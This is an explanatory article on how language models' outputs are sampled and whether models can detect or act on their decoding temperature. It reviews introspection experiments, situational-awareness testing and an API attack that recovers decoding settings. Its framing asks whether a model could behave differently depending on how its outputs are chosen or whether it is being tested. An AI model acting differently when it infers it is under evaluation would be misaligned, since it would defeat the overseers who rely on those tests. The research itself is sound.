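# Do language models know or exploit how their outputs are sampled?

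## What happens between a model's probabilities and its text?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A separate, much simpler program called the decoder uses these probabilities to choose one piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until it chooses a marker that ends the answer. The decoder follows rules called decoding settings, which whoever runs the model can change from one request to the next without changing the network. The same model can produce dull, repetitive text under one setting and incoherent text under another.

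Developers also use a decoder when they train and test models, sometimes with different settings. This raises the questions of whether a model can detect how its outputs are chosen, whether training fits it to one way of choosing them, and whether it could behave differently as a result. Most confusion about these questions comes from mixing up what each part of the system does, so this section first explains the parts.

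### From scores to a token

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks or fragments of a few bytes, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each position the network outputs one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Temperature, written T, enters at this step as a number by which the decoder first divides every logit:

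p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is the probability that the decoder chooses it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, a vocabulary might have only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.02 |

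Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It is zero if one token has all the probability and about 1.10 if the three tokens share it equally. Temperature changes the margins between the tokens but not their ranking. A's score is one point higher than B's, so A is e^(1/T) times as probable as B, which is about 7.4 times at T = 0.5, 2.7 times at T = 1 and 1.6 times at T = 2.

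As T falls towards zero, all the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring token. Greedy decoding picks that token every time. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that offers a temperature of 0 usually treats it as a special case and picks the top token (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

Temperature is applied to one token at a time, so lowering it can make the most probable complete answer less likely to be sampled. Suppose a two-word answer starts with X (probability 0.6) or Y (0.4), and that ten equally likely words can follow X but only one can follow Y. The answer starting with Y is then the most probable, at 0.4, compared with 0.06 for each answer starting with X. Greedy decoding picks X and misses it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the Y answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.31, because it sharpens the choice between X and Y without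 accounting for what comes after.

A different weakness of sampling at T = 1 is that it can draw any of tens of thousands of unlikely tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts their combined probability at a few percent in a typical case. At 3 percent per token, the chance of generating 500 tokens without drawing an unlikely one is about one in four million. Once one is drawn, the model conditions every later token on it.

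Top-p sampling is the common remedy. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) proposed it after finding that GPT-2 fell into loops when the decoder searched for the most probable text and drifted into gibberish when it sampled from the full distribution. In top-p sampling, the decoder keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales what remains. Decoders conventionally apply the temperature before this cut. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the example above loses token C, because A and B together already reach 0.91; A then rises to 0.73 and B to 0.27. At T = 2 the same threshold removes nothing, because A and B reach only 0.81. Because the two settings interact, the temperature alone doesn't fully describe how the text was sampled.

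### Choosing among whole answers

Everything so far concerns one token. A developer can also have the model answer the same question several times and then decide what to do with the complete answers. This is a selection process rather than a decoding setting.

Best-of-N draws N answers, has a scorer rate each one, and keeps the answer with the highest score. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network trained to rate answers. Majority vote, also known as self-consistency, needs no scorer and returns whichever final answer occurs most often. If five attempts at a sum end in 42, 42, 42, 17 and 40, a majority vote returns 42, but best-of-5 returns 17 if the scorer gives the highest score to the working that led there. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) combines the two methods because a reward model makes a correct pick more likely but doesn't guarantee it. It applies best-of-N to many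 random subsets of the answers and takes a vote among the winners.

Both methods depend on variety. Under greedy decoding the N answers would be practically the same, and there would be nothing to select from.

### What the network receives

Temperature, top-p and token selection all come after the network's last layer. Hydari and Iqbal show that the network turns the tokens so far into a vector, then compares it with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary to produce the logits. Temperature does not appear in this calculation, so identical preceding text gives identical logits at every temperature, apart from small numerical differences caused by how a server batches and rounds its arithmetic.

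Researchers rely on this in practice. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of open models for a random whole number and calculated how often each number would come up under 29 decoding configurations. Ansari stored the logits once and applied each temperature and cut-off to them afterwards, so the configurations needed no extra runs of the network. This method would give wrong answers if the logits depended on the temperature in force. Ansari compared one case with real output, 5,000 generations from a small Qwen model at T = 0.7. The most common number had a calculated share of 0.579 and a share of 0.587 in the samples. The comparison covered one model and one prompt, and Ansari ran it to check the code rather than to test a claim about transformers, but the agreement is what the architecture predicts.

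Sampling settings can change a model's logits, but only by changing the preceding text. If a model runs twice on the same prompt, once at a low temperature and once at a high one, the logits for the first token will match. A few tokens later the two texts usually differ, and from there on the logits differ because the texts do. Holtzman and colleagues documented a strong case of this in GPT-2, where each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another. A decoder that favours probable tokens can thus produce repetitive text, which then changes the logits.

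Within a conversation, a model can get information about its sampling settings in two ways. Someone can state them, for instance in the instructions at the top of the conversation, though the statement may be false. Or the model can pick up traces of them in the tokens already chosen. At positions like the three-token example, the decoder passes over the top token about 13 times in 100 at T = 0.5, 33 times at T = 1 and 49 times at T = 2, give or take three to five. Anyone with both the logits and the text could tell these temperatures apart after a page or so. Real text provides less evidence, since at many positions one token is nearly certain and the temperature makes little difference. *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also explains that in ordinary generation, the system discards the probability distribution after each draw and passes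 on only the chosen token. To compare each token with the probability it had given that token, the model would have to recover the probability from its own internal computation over the earlier text, which is not ruled out but which the architecture does not guarantee.

Ordinary chat systems feed only the chosen token back into the model. Zhuang and colleagues built a method that instead feeds back a blend of the chosen token and the distribution it came from, giving the distribution more weight when the model is uncertain. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points across four models and four reasoning and coding benchmarks. If the distribution in the blend is the one the decoder sampled from, after temperature and any other sampling settings are applied, then those settings directly affect the model's next input.

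Best-of-N selection leaves even fewer traces. The model generates each of the N candidates separately, without the others in its context and before the scorer has rated any of them, so no token in a candidate can reveal what N is or that a selection will take place. The selected candidate may become context for the next turn, but it looks like any other answer.

### Where a sampler enters training

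The other way a decoder can affect a model is through training, by changing its weights rather than its context. Not every training stage uses a decoder.

Pretraining, the long first stage, runs on text that already exists. The training program goes through a document token by token and adjusts the weights to raise the probability the network gives to the actual next token. The program doesn't sample any tokens, but it computes those probabilities at a temperature of T = 1. Sampling at T = 1 without a cut-off is therefore the only setting that reproduces the distribution the network has learned, as Aboulalaâ observes.

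Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, works the same way on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. The common form of preference training also works this way. It takes two fixed answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups these methods together as off-policy learning, meaning that the text comes from somewhere other than the current model.

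In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the current model answers a prompt, a program or another model scores the answer, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. This text is on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generated it, and a decoder with particular settings chose every token. The common algorithms require on-policy text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that they compute a ratio between the probabilities that the new and old versions of the model give to an answer, and that this ratio is meaningless if a different model produced the answer.

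*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that during reinforcement learning the model gave eight answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, which means no cut-off. The update subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If three of the eight are correct and a correct answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.375, so the correct answers get a push of +0.625 and the wrong ones −0.375. Some developers instead reward the whole group if any one answer succeeds, a goal known as pass@k. An answer that the decoder never drew gets no direct push, so the sampling settings determine which of the model's possible answers the training ever scores.

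The Olmo recipe also shows that the stages are not entirely separate. For preference training, the team took the better answers from Qwen 3 32B, a model from Alibaba, and the worse ones from a much smaller Qwen model. The fine-tuning examples include long reasoning traces written by other models. A decoder chose those tokens too, but from another model's probabilities, so the effects of sampling can reach Olmo indirectly. For mathematics and coding tests of the base model, before any of this post-training, the team used neither of the reinforcement learning values. It set both temperature and top-p to 0.6, after trying a range of settings on five models to find one that scored well on both single and multiple attempts.

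### Shaped, informed, or acting

The question of whether models "know" about their sampler runs together three claims that need different evidence.

A sampler shapes a model if the sampling settings used in training affected the model's weights. To test this, a researcher could train two copies of a model identically except for the sampling temperature, then compare their logits on the same text. A difference would show that temperature affected the weights, but not that either copy represents temperature or can distinguish high-temperature runs from low-temperature ones.

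A model carries information about its sampler if its internal activations or its answers vary with the current settings reliably enough for someone to infer the settings from them. By the argument above, that information must have come from the text or from a statement of the settings. Sampling at a very high temperature produces garbled text, and any competent reader could guess the reason, so a model can guess correctly without using anything it has learned about itself. It can also be right by chance, if it names a common default that happens to be in use.

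A model acts on information about its sampler if that information changes its behaviour. This is the hardest thing to show, because behaviour changes with temperature anyway. In the three-token example, C turns up 2 percent of the time at T = 0.5 and 19 percent at T = 2, with the same weights, the same logits and no information about the sampler. If C were the first word of a harmful answer, a tester would see harmful answers more often at the higher temperature, but the decoder alone would be causing the difference. GPT-2's repetition loops are even easier to misread, because the logits do change in response to the tokens the decoder chose. A tendency to continue repetitive text explains that change without any inference about decoding. A convincing test would have to hold the actual settings fixed, vary only what the model is told or shown about them, and find that the logits move in a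 direction that makes sense for the settings the model was led to expect.

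## Can a model tell at what temperature it is running?

Temperature is not an input to the network, so a model whose instructions don't mention it has to infer it from text that has already been sampled. How much a text can reveal about temperature is a statistical question, and answering it first makes the experiments easier to interpret.

### How much a text gives away

In the simplest version of the task, a decoder ran at either T = 1 or T = 0.5, and someone who can see the model's probabilities at every position must decide which. The standard method is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the chosen tokens at one temperature divided by their probability at the other. The ratios for successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total, in nats, measures the evidence for one temperature over the other.

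Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at T = 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1, so at T = 0.5 the probabilities are about 0.988 and 0.012. If the decoder picks the favourite, we learn very little, because that pick is only 1.1 times as likely at T = 0.5 as at T = 1. If it picks the other token we learn much more, because that pick is 8.2 times as likely at T = 1. When the true temperature is 1, the average evidence from one such choice is

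0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.988) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.012) ≈ 0.13 nats

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so reaching them takes roughly 24 choices of this kind.

Individual texts vary a lot around that average. If the less likely token turns up three times in the 24 choices, the odds are 78 to 1 in favour of T = 1. They fall to about 9 to 1 if it turns up twice, and are roughly even if it turns up once. At T = 1 it turns up once or not at all in 29 percent of cases, which gives the reader no good reason to favour the right answer. When the true temperature is 0.5, evidence builds more slowly, at about 0.07 nats per choice, because seeing the likelier token is weaker evidence than seeing the less likely one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 then takes about 45 choices.

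Most positions in ordinary text are less informative than this. If the favourite has a probability of 0.999, the average evidence falls to about 0.006 nats, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 500 choices. Even that figure is optimistic, because nearly all of the evidence comes from choosing another token, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each position and never happens in about 60 percent of texts of that length. A choice between two equally probable tokens provides no evidence, because they stay equally probable at every temperature. Useful positions have a clear favourite and an alternative with a reasonable chance of being chosen.

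A model has no evidence about its temperature before the first token, and very little after one short sentence. A long text can also be uninformative if each word nearly forces the next, as in a recited poem or a worked sum. Temperatures that are further apart are easier to separate. If a model running at T = 1.5 chooses between two tokens whose probabilities at T = 1 are 0.9 and 0.1, nine such choices are enough on average to favor T = 1.5 over T = 0.5 by 20 to 1. A real vocabulary also has thousands of very unlikely tokens, and drawing from them is a further sign of high temperature that a two-token example can't show.

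### What an outsider can recover

A model can do this calculation on text it did not write. *Estimating Text Temperature* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) turns it into a general estimator. The program runs a language model over a finished text, records the logit of each token that appears, and finds the temperature at which the expected total of those logits equals the observed total. Suppose each position has three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The expected logit of the sampled token is 1.85 at T = 0.5, 1.58 at T = 1 and 1.32 at T = 2. If the observed average over many such positions is 1.58, the estimated temperature is 1.

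Mikhaylovskiy generated 200-token texts with a range of small and medium-sized open models, ten at each of 25 temperatures from almost 0 to 2.4, without top-p or any other cut-off. When the same model generated a text and estimated its temperature, most estimates were close to the true setting. The estimates failed at low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text, and drifted from the true setting at high temperatures for reasons Mikhaylovskiy could not explain.

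Models could often estimate another model's temperature too, but accuracy depended on the pair. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated one another's temperatures reasonably well, and did better within their own family. Several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 consistently overestimated the temperature, which Mikhaylovskiy attributes to the narrower probability distributions of fine-tuned and reasoning models. Pairs involving Gemma or Phi often showed almost no correlation.

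The estimator also returns a temperature for human-written text, which involves no sampling temperature. Its estimates for collections of such text were near 1, from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for news items and jokes. The method measures how surprising a text is to a particular model, which depends on more than sampling temperature.

An outsider who can send requests to a system has a further advantage, because they can ask for the same token again and again. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, used this to recover the settings of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo. They repeated one prompt many times, counted how often each next token appeared, and compared the counts with the model's own probabilities. For any two tokens i and j,

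T = ln(p_i / p_j) / ln(q_i / q_j)

where p is the model's probability before the decoding settings apply and q is the observed frequency. If the model makes A 2.7 times as probable as B, and A turns up 7.4 times as often, then T is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. The formula still works when the decoder also uses top-p sampling, as long as both tokens survive the cut, because the rescaling cancels out of the ratio. For the four versions of GPT-3, the whole procedure cost between $0.80 and $40.

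The attack by Naseh and colleagues needs at least approximate values for the model's probabilities. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) avoids this requirement for cut-offs such as top-p by using prompts whose answers have a nearly known distribution. When the researchers repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the roll of a twenty-sided die, only 14 of the 20 numbers appeared, which suggests that the decoder was discarding the rest. Four such prompts gave estimates of p between 0.74 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. The researchers could not check this estimate because OpenAI had not published the setting, and they note that a model that assigns uneven probabilities to the die's numbers could produce the same gaps.

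Within a single conversation, a model gets only one sample at each position, so it has to pool evidence across positions with different probabilities. One possible advantage is that it computed those probabilities itself when it wrote the text.

### Asking Gemini

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked a model this question directly. They used Google's Gemini Pro 1.0, whose temperature could be set from 0 to 2, because its output varied more across that range than that of the newer Gemini Pro 1.5. They chose to study temperature because people have nothing like it, so no human text describes what it is like to run at T = 1.5. When a model describes how it wrote a poem, however, it may be imitating the way human writers talk about writing. The newer model's account of writing a poem, for example, included reading it aloud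 several times.

They first asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, with no further context. Gemini usually replied that it didn't have one, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. They then told it that it was a language model with a temperature parameter, and asked whether the setting was high or low. At T = 0.5, Gemini listed the usual signs of each, noted that its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising, and correctly guessed low. At T = 1.5, it rambled about "shadow parameters" and never reached an estimate.

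The most successful prompt asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants, then a paragraph reflecting on whether the temperature was high or low given that sentence, and finally the word HIGH or LOW. At T = 0.5, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At T = 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", called the sentence whimsical, and answered HIGH.

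An appendix gives ten more answers at the high setting, of which eight end in HIGH and two in LOW. Comșa and Shanahan selected the examples to illustrate a concept and left measurement to others, so these counts aren't a success rate. In one of the two errors, the model wrote a short, plain sentence about montane elephants and judged it to be LOW. In the other, it called its sentence "passably dull" and then produced a long, increasingly garbled reflection before concluding LOW. The reflection was much better evidence of a high temperature than the sentence was, but the model had been asked to judge the sentence.

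Comșa and Shanahan count the correct reports as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires that a report be correct about some part of the model's inner workings and that the same part helped to cause the report. Here the temperature affects the style of the sentence, the model reasons about the style, and that reasoning produces the report. The model's report about the poem doesn't qualify, because what it said about reading aloud had no connection to how it produced the text.

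### Factual, neutral and crazy sentences

If a model judges its temperature by the style of its output, a prompt that changes the style should change its answer even when the temperature stays the same. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the original Gemini models were no longer available. They kept the form of the elephant prompt but asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, and varied the subject among elephants, unicorns and murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 runs per model.

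The instruction largely determined the answer. All four models nearly always answered HIGH after writing a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. The subject of the sentence mattered less, but three of the four models answered HIGH more often for an imaginary animal than for an elephant.

Someone with access to the logits would not make this mistake. When a prompt asks for a crazy sentence, the model gives strange words a high probability, so strange words alone don't indicate the temperature. The evidence is in how improbable each word was given the prompt. The models were treating "creative" as a synonym for "high temperature", which is a common but rough way of explaining temperature to users. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) tested the idea on stories written by Llama 2-Chat and found that changing the temperature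 does not, in general, let the model reach different regions of its embedding space, where texts with similar content lie close together.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues tested whether a model judges its own temperature better than another model can. They took the sentences generated at 0.5 or below and at 1.5 or above, and gave each one, with a description of the prompt, to all four models running at temperature 0. They then compared three cases: a model judging a sentence it had just written, the same model judging its own sentence presented as someone else's, and a different model judging the sentence. Neither self-reports nor predictions were more accurate than chance, and self-reports were no more accurate than other models' predictions.

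The design partly explains the low accuracy. Half of the temperature settings were low and half were high, so a model that always answers HIGH for crazy sentences and LOW for factual ones is right about half the time on both kinds. Even perfect judgement on the neutral sentences would have raised its overall score only to about two-thirds. The models scored at chance overall, so they can't have done well on the neutral sentences either.

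A comparison in which every model scores at chance is also a weak test of which has better access, because one sentence may not contain enough evidence for a real advantage to show. Self-reporting models had a small handicap because the decoder sampled their answers at the temperature they were trying to judge. A model that gives HIGH a probability of 0.9 at T = 1 will output it only 81 percent of the time at T = 1.5, and 75 percent at T = 2.

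One detail points the other way and probably matters more. Before giving its verdict, a self-reporting model had also written a paragraph of reflection at the temperature in question, while the predicting models were given only the sentence. The self-reporting models therefore had several times as much evidence and still did no better.

### Two hundred stories

An informal experiment with GPT-4 had a more positive result. LessWrong user Lovre asked a mid-2023 version of the model to write a story at a temperature drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5, then asked it to guess the temperature. Lovre always sampled the guess at T = 1, so a high temperature could not garble it.

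Over 200 stories, the guesses correlated with the true temperatures at about 0.62. Given two stories written at different temperatures, GPT-4 assigned the higher number to the one written at the higher temperature 73 percent of the time, with ties counted as half, and 83 percent of the time when the temperatures were more than 0.3 apart. Lovre had left out temperatures below 0.5 because the stories were all much like the one at temperature 0, and temperatures above 1.5 because the model so often produced gibberish that the task became too easy.

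Length is the obvious explanation for the difference from the elephant sentences. Suppose that one position in ten is as informative as the 0.9 and 0.1 choice. A sentence of 15 tokens then provides about 0.2 nats of evidence for T = 1 over T = 0.5, or odds of 1.2 to 1. A story of 500 tokens provides more than 6 nats, or odds of over 500 to 1, though GPT-4 used far less than all of that evidence. Longer texts are also more likely to become incoherent at a high temperature, since each odd word becomes context for the next.

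Other differences between the experiments could also have contributed. Lovre's prompt didn't push the style in either direction. The scoring was also more forgiving, because a model that guesses 0.7 for low-temperature stories and 0.8 for high-temperature ones puts every pair in the right order, but would get half the stories wrong if it had to label each one HIGH or LOW. The models also differed, and Comșa and Shanahan had noticed that the newer of their two Gemini models varied less with temperature. The range of temperatures can't explain the difference, since Song and colleagues compared settings at least 1.0 apart and should have had the easier task. Length is the most likely explanation, but it isn't established, because none of these experiments varied length while keeping everything else fixed.

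The GPT-4 result shows that a model can extract some information about temperature from a long enough text. It doesn't show that the model used information unavailable to other readers, because Lovre never gave the stories to a different model and didn't carry out a planned comparison with human readers.

### What counts as introspection

Song and colleagues object that the lightweight definition counts cases nobody would normally call introspection. In their analogy, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, wakes them, shows them the thermometer and asks whether they have a fever. The person answers correctly, and a causal chain runs from their body through the thermometer to the answer, so the case meets the definition.

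They propose a stricter definition, which requires privileged access. Introspection is a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less. The person with the thermometer doesn't meet this definition, because anyone else in the room could read the same number. Gemini doesn't either, because anyone could ask it for a sentence about elephants and judge the style. They want the stricter definition because a model's self-report offers no new way of checking the model if an outside evaluator could learn everything in it with no more computation.

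Comșa and Shanahan partly answer this by saying that an introspective report should also rest on the model's internal activity at the time of the report, which an experimenter's thermometer arguably does not. It's unclear how far this helps them, since Gemini based its verdict on a sentence it had already finished. They handle this by treating everything in a single response as one operation of one system. Their better defence is that human self-knowledge may work in a similar way. A line of work in psychology and philosophy holds that people often learn about their own minds the way they learn about other people's, by observing behaviour and interpreting it. Someone who realises from the typing errors in their last message that they are too tired to work has learned something true about themselves, and a colleague could have learned it from the same message.

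The stricter definition has problems too. A transformer's activations depend only on its weights and the preceding text, so a copy of the model given the same transcript will compute the same activations. If such a copy counts as a third party, no ordinary language model has privileged access to anything about its current run. The definition also judges a report by whether it is more accurate than an outsider's, not by how the model produced it. Suppose a model has a working internal monitor that records how improbable each of its chosen tokens was. At T = 2 the text is garbled and any reader can tell why, so the monitor gives no advantage and the model's report doesn't count as introspection. At T = 1.1, where the effect on the text is subtler, the same monitor might let the model beat every outsider, and its report would then count.

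Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but argue that it isn't enough, because everything a model does is a computation over its own hidden states. The model must also represent those states as its own. They borrow the example of a bimetallic strip, which bends as the room warms up, but there is little point in saying that it represents temperature unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. Similarly, a circuit that makes the word HIGH more likely after a run of improbable tokens could produce accurate reports without any self-monitoring in their sense. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly concludes from the temperature dispute that accurate answers alone often fail to establish introspection and that researchers need evidence about the internal process.

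Temperature is an awkward test case for any of these definitions. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines "strict privileged access" to a quantity as the case where an observer with only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. In a short text, the network has almost no information about temperature to encode. In a long text at a high temperature, an observer can recover the temperature too. Privileged access is possible only between these cases, where the text is long enough to reveal the temperature to a reader who has the model's exact probabilities but not to one who has to guess them. Mikhaylovskiy's results suggest that this range exists, because temperature estimates were best when the estimating model matched or closely resembled the generating one. Whether a model retains those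 probabilities in a form it can use is a separate question, which depends on its internal signals of surprise rather than on the content of its text.

A negative result on temperature therefore doesn't settle whether models have privileged access to other things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. It cites an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In other tests, however, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical tracked their own probabilities no better than those of other models.

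The most carefully controlled positive result that Singh and colleagues know of comes from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using randomly generated preferences that the training data never stated. When asked how heavily they weighted each factor, the two models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. For models without the training, the correlations were close to zero. But fine-tuning had stored those preferences in the network's parameters, where later runs could draw on them, and the temperature of the current run is not stored there.

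Lederman and Mahowald, two of the four researchers who ran the temperature experiments, have since treated a different kind of experiment as a demonstration of privileged access. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), they build on *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), in which researchers alter a model's activations directly and ask whether it notices. The earlier paper concludes that current models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. So the disagreement over temperature is mostly about whether this particular task shows privileged access, and on that point Song and colleagues have the better case.

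The dispute matters less for what a model could do with information about its sampler. A model that infers a high temperature from its own garbled text could in principle respond by writing more cautiously, even if every reader can infer the same thing. Privileged access would matter only if the model had to detect a setting that its text didn't reveal to others.

### Temperature as one fact among many

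Researchers use the term situational awareness for a model's knowledge about itself and its circumstances, such as what kind of system it is and whether it is being tested.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) is a large collection of questions for measuring situational awareness in language models. Comșa and Shanahan report that it includes a category for introspection, and that the models scored above chance but far below human level.

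A model can learn from its training data that it is a language model, that language models have a temperature, and that 1 is a common default, but not the temperature of its current conversation. In the Gemini transcripts, the model lacked the general knowledge that language models have a temperature when given the bare prompt, and it denied having one. When the prompt supplied that knowledge, Gemini could sometimes work out its current temperature.

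Randomness also complicates any test of situational awareness. In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, a co-author of the dataset, describes Claude 3 Opus guessing that a question might come from a study of self-awareness in language models. The team sampled answers at temperature 1, so one perceptive reply could have been chance, and Evans relies on having seen such replies often. Likewise, a model that answered HIGH or LOW at random would have produced some convincing examples in the elephant transcripts.

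All the models in these temperature experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. Papers from September and October 2026, including the one by Aoki and colleagues, still rely on the 2025 results. Repeating the experiments has also become harder. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 205 models, 33 of which don't let users control the temperature. These include 27 from OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family, which reject the setting, and five Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 onward, which either reject or ignore it.

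Newer models may well do better where a test is possible. Many of them write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Comșa and Shanahan point out that a model could examine its own output there, out of the user's sight. A few thousand tokens of reasoning contain far more evidence about temperature than a sentence about elephants, provided that enough of the tokens had several plausible alternatives. A fair repetition of the experiment would vary the length of the reasoning, keep the requested style neutral, and test whether other models could infer the temperature equally well from the same text.

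## Does a model register internally how its text was chosen?

A model can judge its temperature by more than the style of its text only if it has an internal record of how improbable each chosen token was. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found such a record in open models. The paper was about whether a model processes its own text differently from someone else's, not about temperature.

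### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at every position in a text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, which is the entropy of a choice between two tokens when one has a 99.7 percent probability. On web pages without chat formatting, its median was 1.74 nats, about as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely tokens.

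Web pages differ from chat answers in many ways besides authorship, so the researchers also ran a closer comparison. Five models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as what causes thunder and how to make a good cup of coffee. Each model then read all five sets of answers, placed where its own answer would normally appear. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model writing more predictable prose would not explain this result, because all five readers would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

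They report an overall difference of a factor of three to four across model families and sizes, but their comparison of sizes is less uniform. Models with about 2 billion parameters had roughly the same entropy on their own text as on other models' text, or slightly more. The gap grew at 8 and 30 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. They tested only two or three models at each size, all well behind the best models of 2026.

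The gap doesn't depend on the usual tone of a chat assistant. It remained when all five models were told to write as a pirate or a scientist. When Llama wrote text under one of eight personas and read it under the same persona or a different one, its entropy was lowest when the two matched, and lowest of all when both were the default assistant.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but that term may be too strong for the entropy results alone. A network trained only on contracts would have low entropy on contracts, whoever wrote them. Post-training likewise makes a model more confident on answers like those in its training examples, and its own answers may simply be the closest match. G. and Lindsey also suggest that familiarity contributes.

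Activations provide more direct evidence. Researchers gave Llama two versions of the same kind of conversation, one with its own answers and one with answers from a small Qwen model, and looked for the directions in activation space that track surprisal and entropy. The directions for the two versions were almost unrelated, although the model and the chat format were the same. Something in the network therefore differs between Llama's own text and the Qwen model's, but the Qwen model is much weaker, so its answers would have differed in quality as well as authorship.

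### When the effect appears in training

Olmo 3 is useful here because its developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. G. and Lindsey had each 32-billion-parameter checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five other models.

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without chat formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Almost no gap | Almost no gap |
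| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy on its own text | Higher entropy on its own text |
| After preference training | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy in general, but that alone would not explain why the gap between a model's own text and other text widens.

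More surprisingly, the effect appears before reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning and this form of preference training are both off-policy, so a model can come to treat its own text differently without having trained on it.

G. and Lindsey offer a tentative explanation. Fine-tuning adjusts the model only on the assistant's turns, which makes its predictions more confident there. A confident model rarely produces tokens that it considered improbable, and a run of probable tokens lowers its entropy further through a mechanism that base models already have. On this account, the model needs no special detector for its own writing, because it already assigns that writing a higher probability than other text.

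Preference training also matters for a different kind of self-monitoring. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Models detected the change at moderate rates, with no false alarms, and did best in their trained assistant persona. According to a summary by Macar, the ability is absent in base models and emerges with training that contrasts preferred and rejected answers. Neither project explains why such training has this effect.

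### From a surprising token to a flatter distribution

To test the mechanism, G. and Lindsey kept a text fixed and changed only its last token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on the text and record its next-token distribution, with entropy H.
2. Choose a token from a particular rank in that distribution, note its surprisal S, and append it to the text.
3. Run the network again and record the new entropy, H′.
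4. Repeat with tokens from twenty ranks, from the most probable to the unlikely, and then with other texts.

In one example, the most probable next word was "were", "lived" was also likely, and "built" was more surprising but still plausible. Because the text before the appended word is identical, any difference in H′ must come from that word.

They found a roughly linear relation:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

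The left side is the proportional change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the excess surprisal, or how much more surprising the token was than an average draw from the distribution. The number a is the model's sensitivity to that excess, and β is the change in entropy after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

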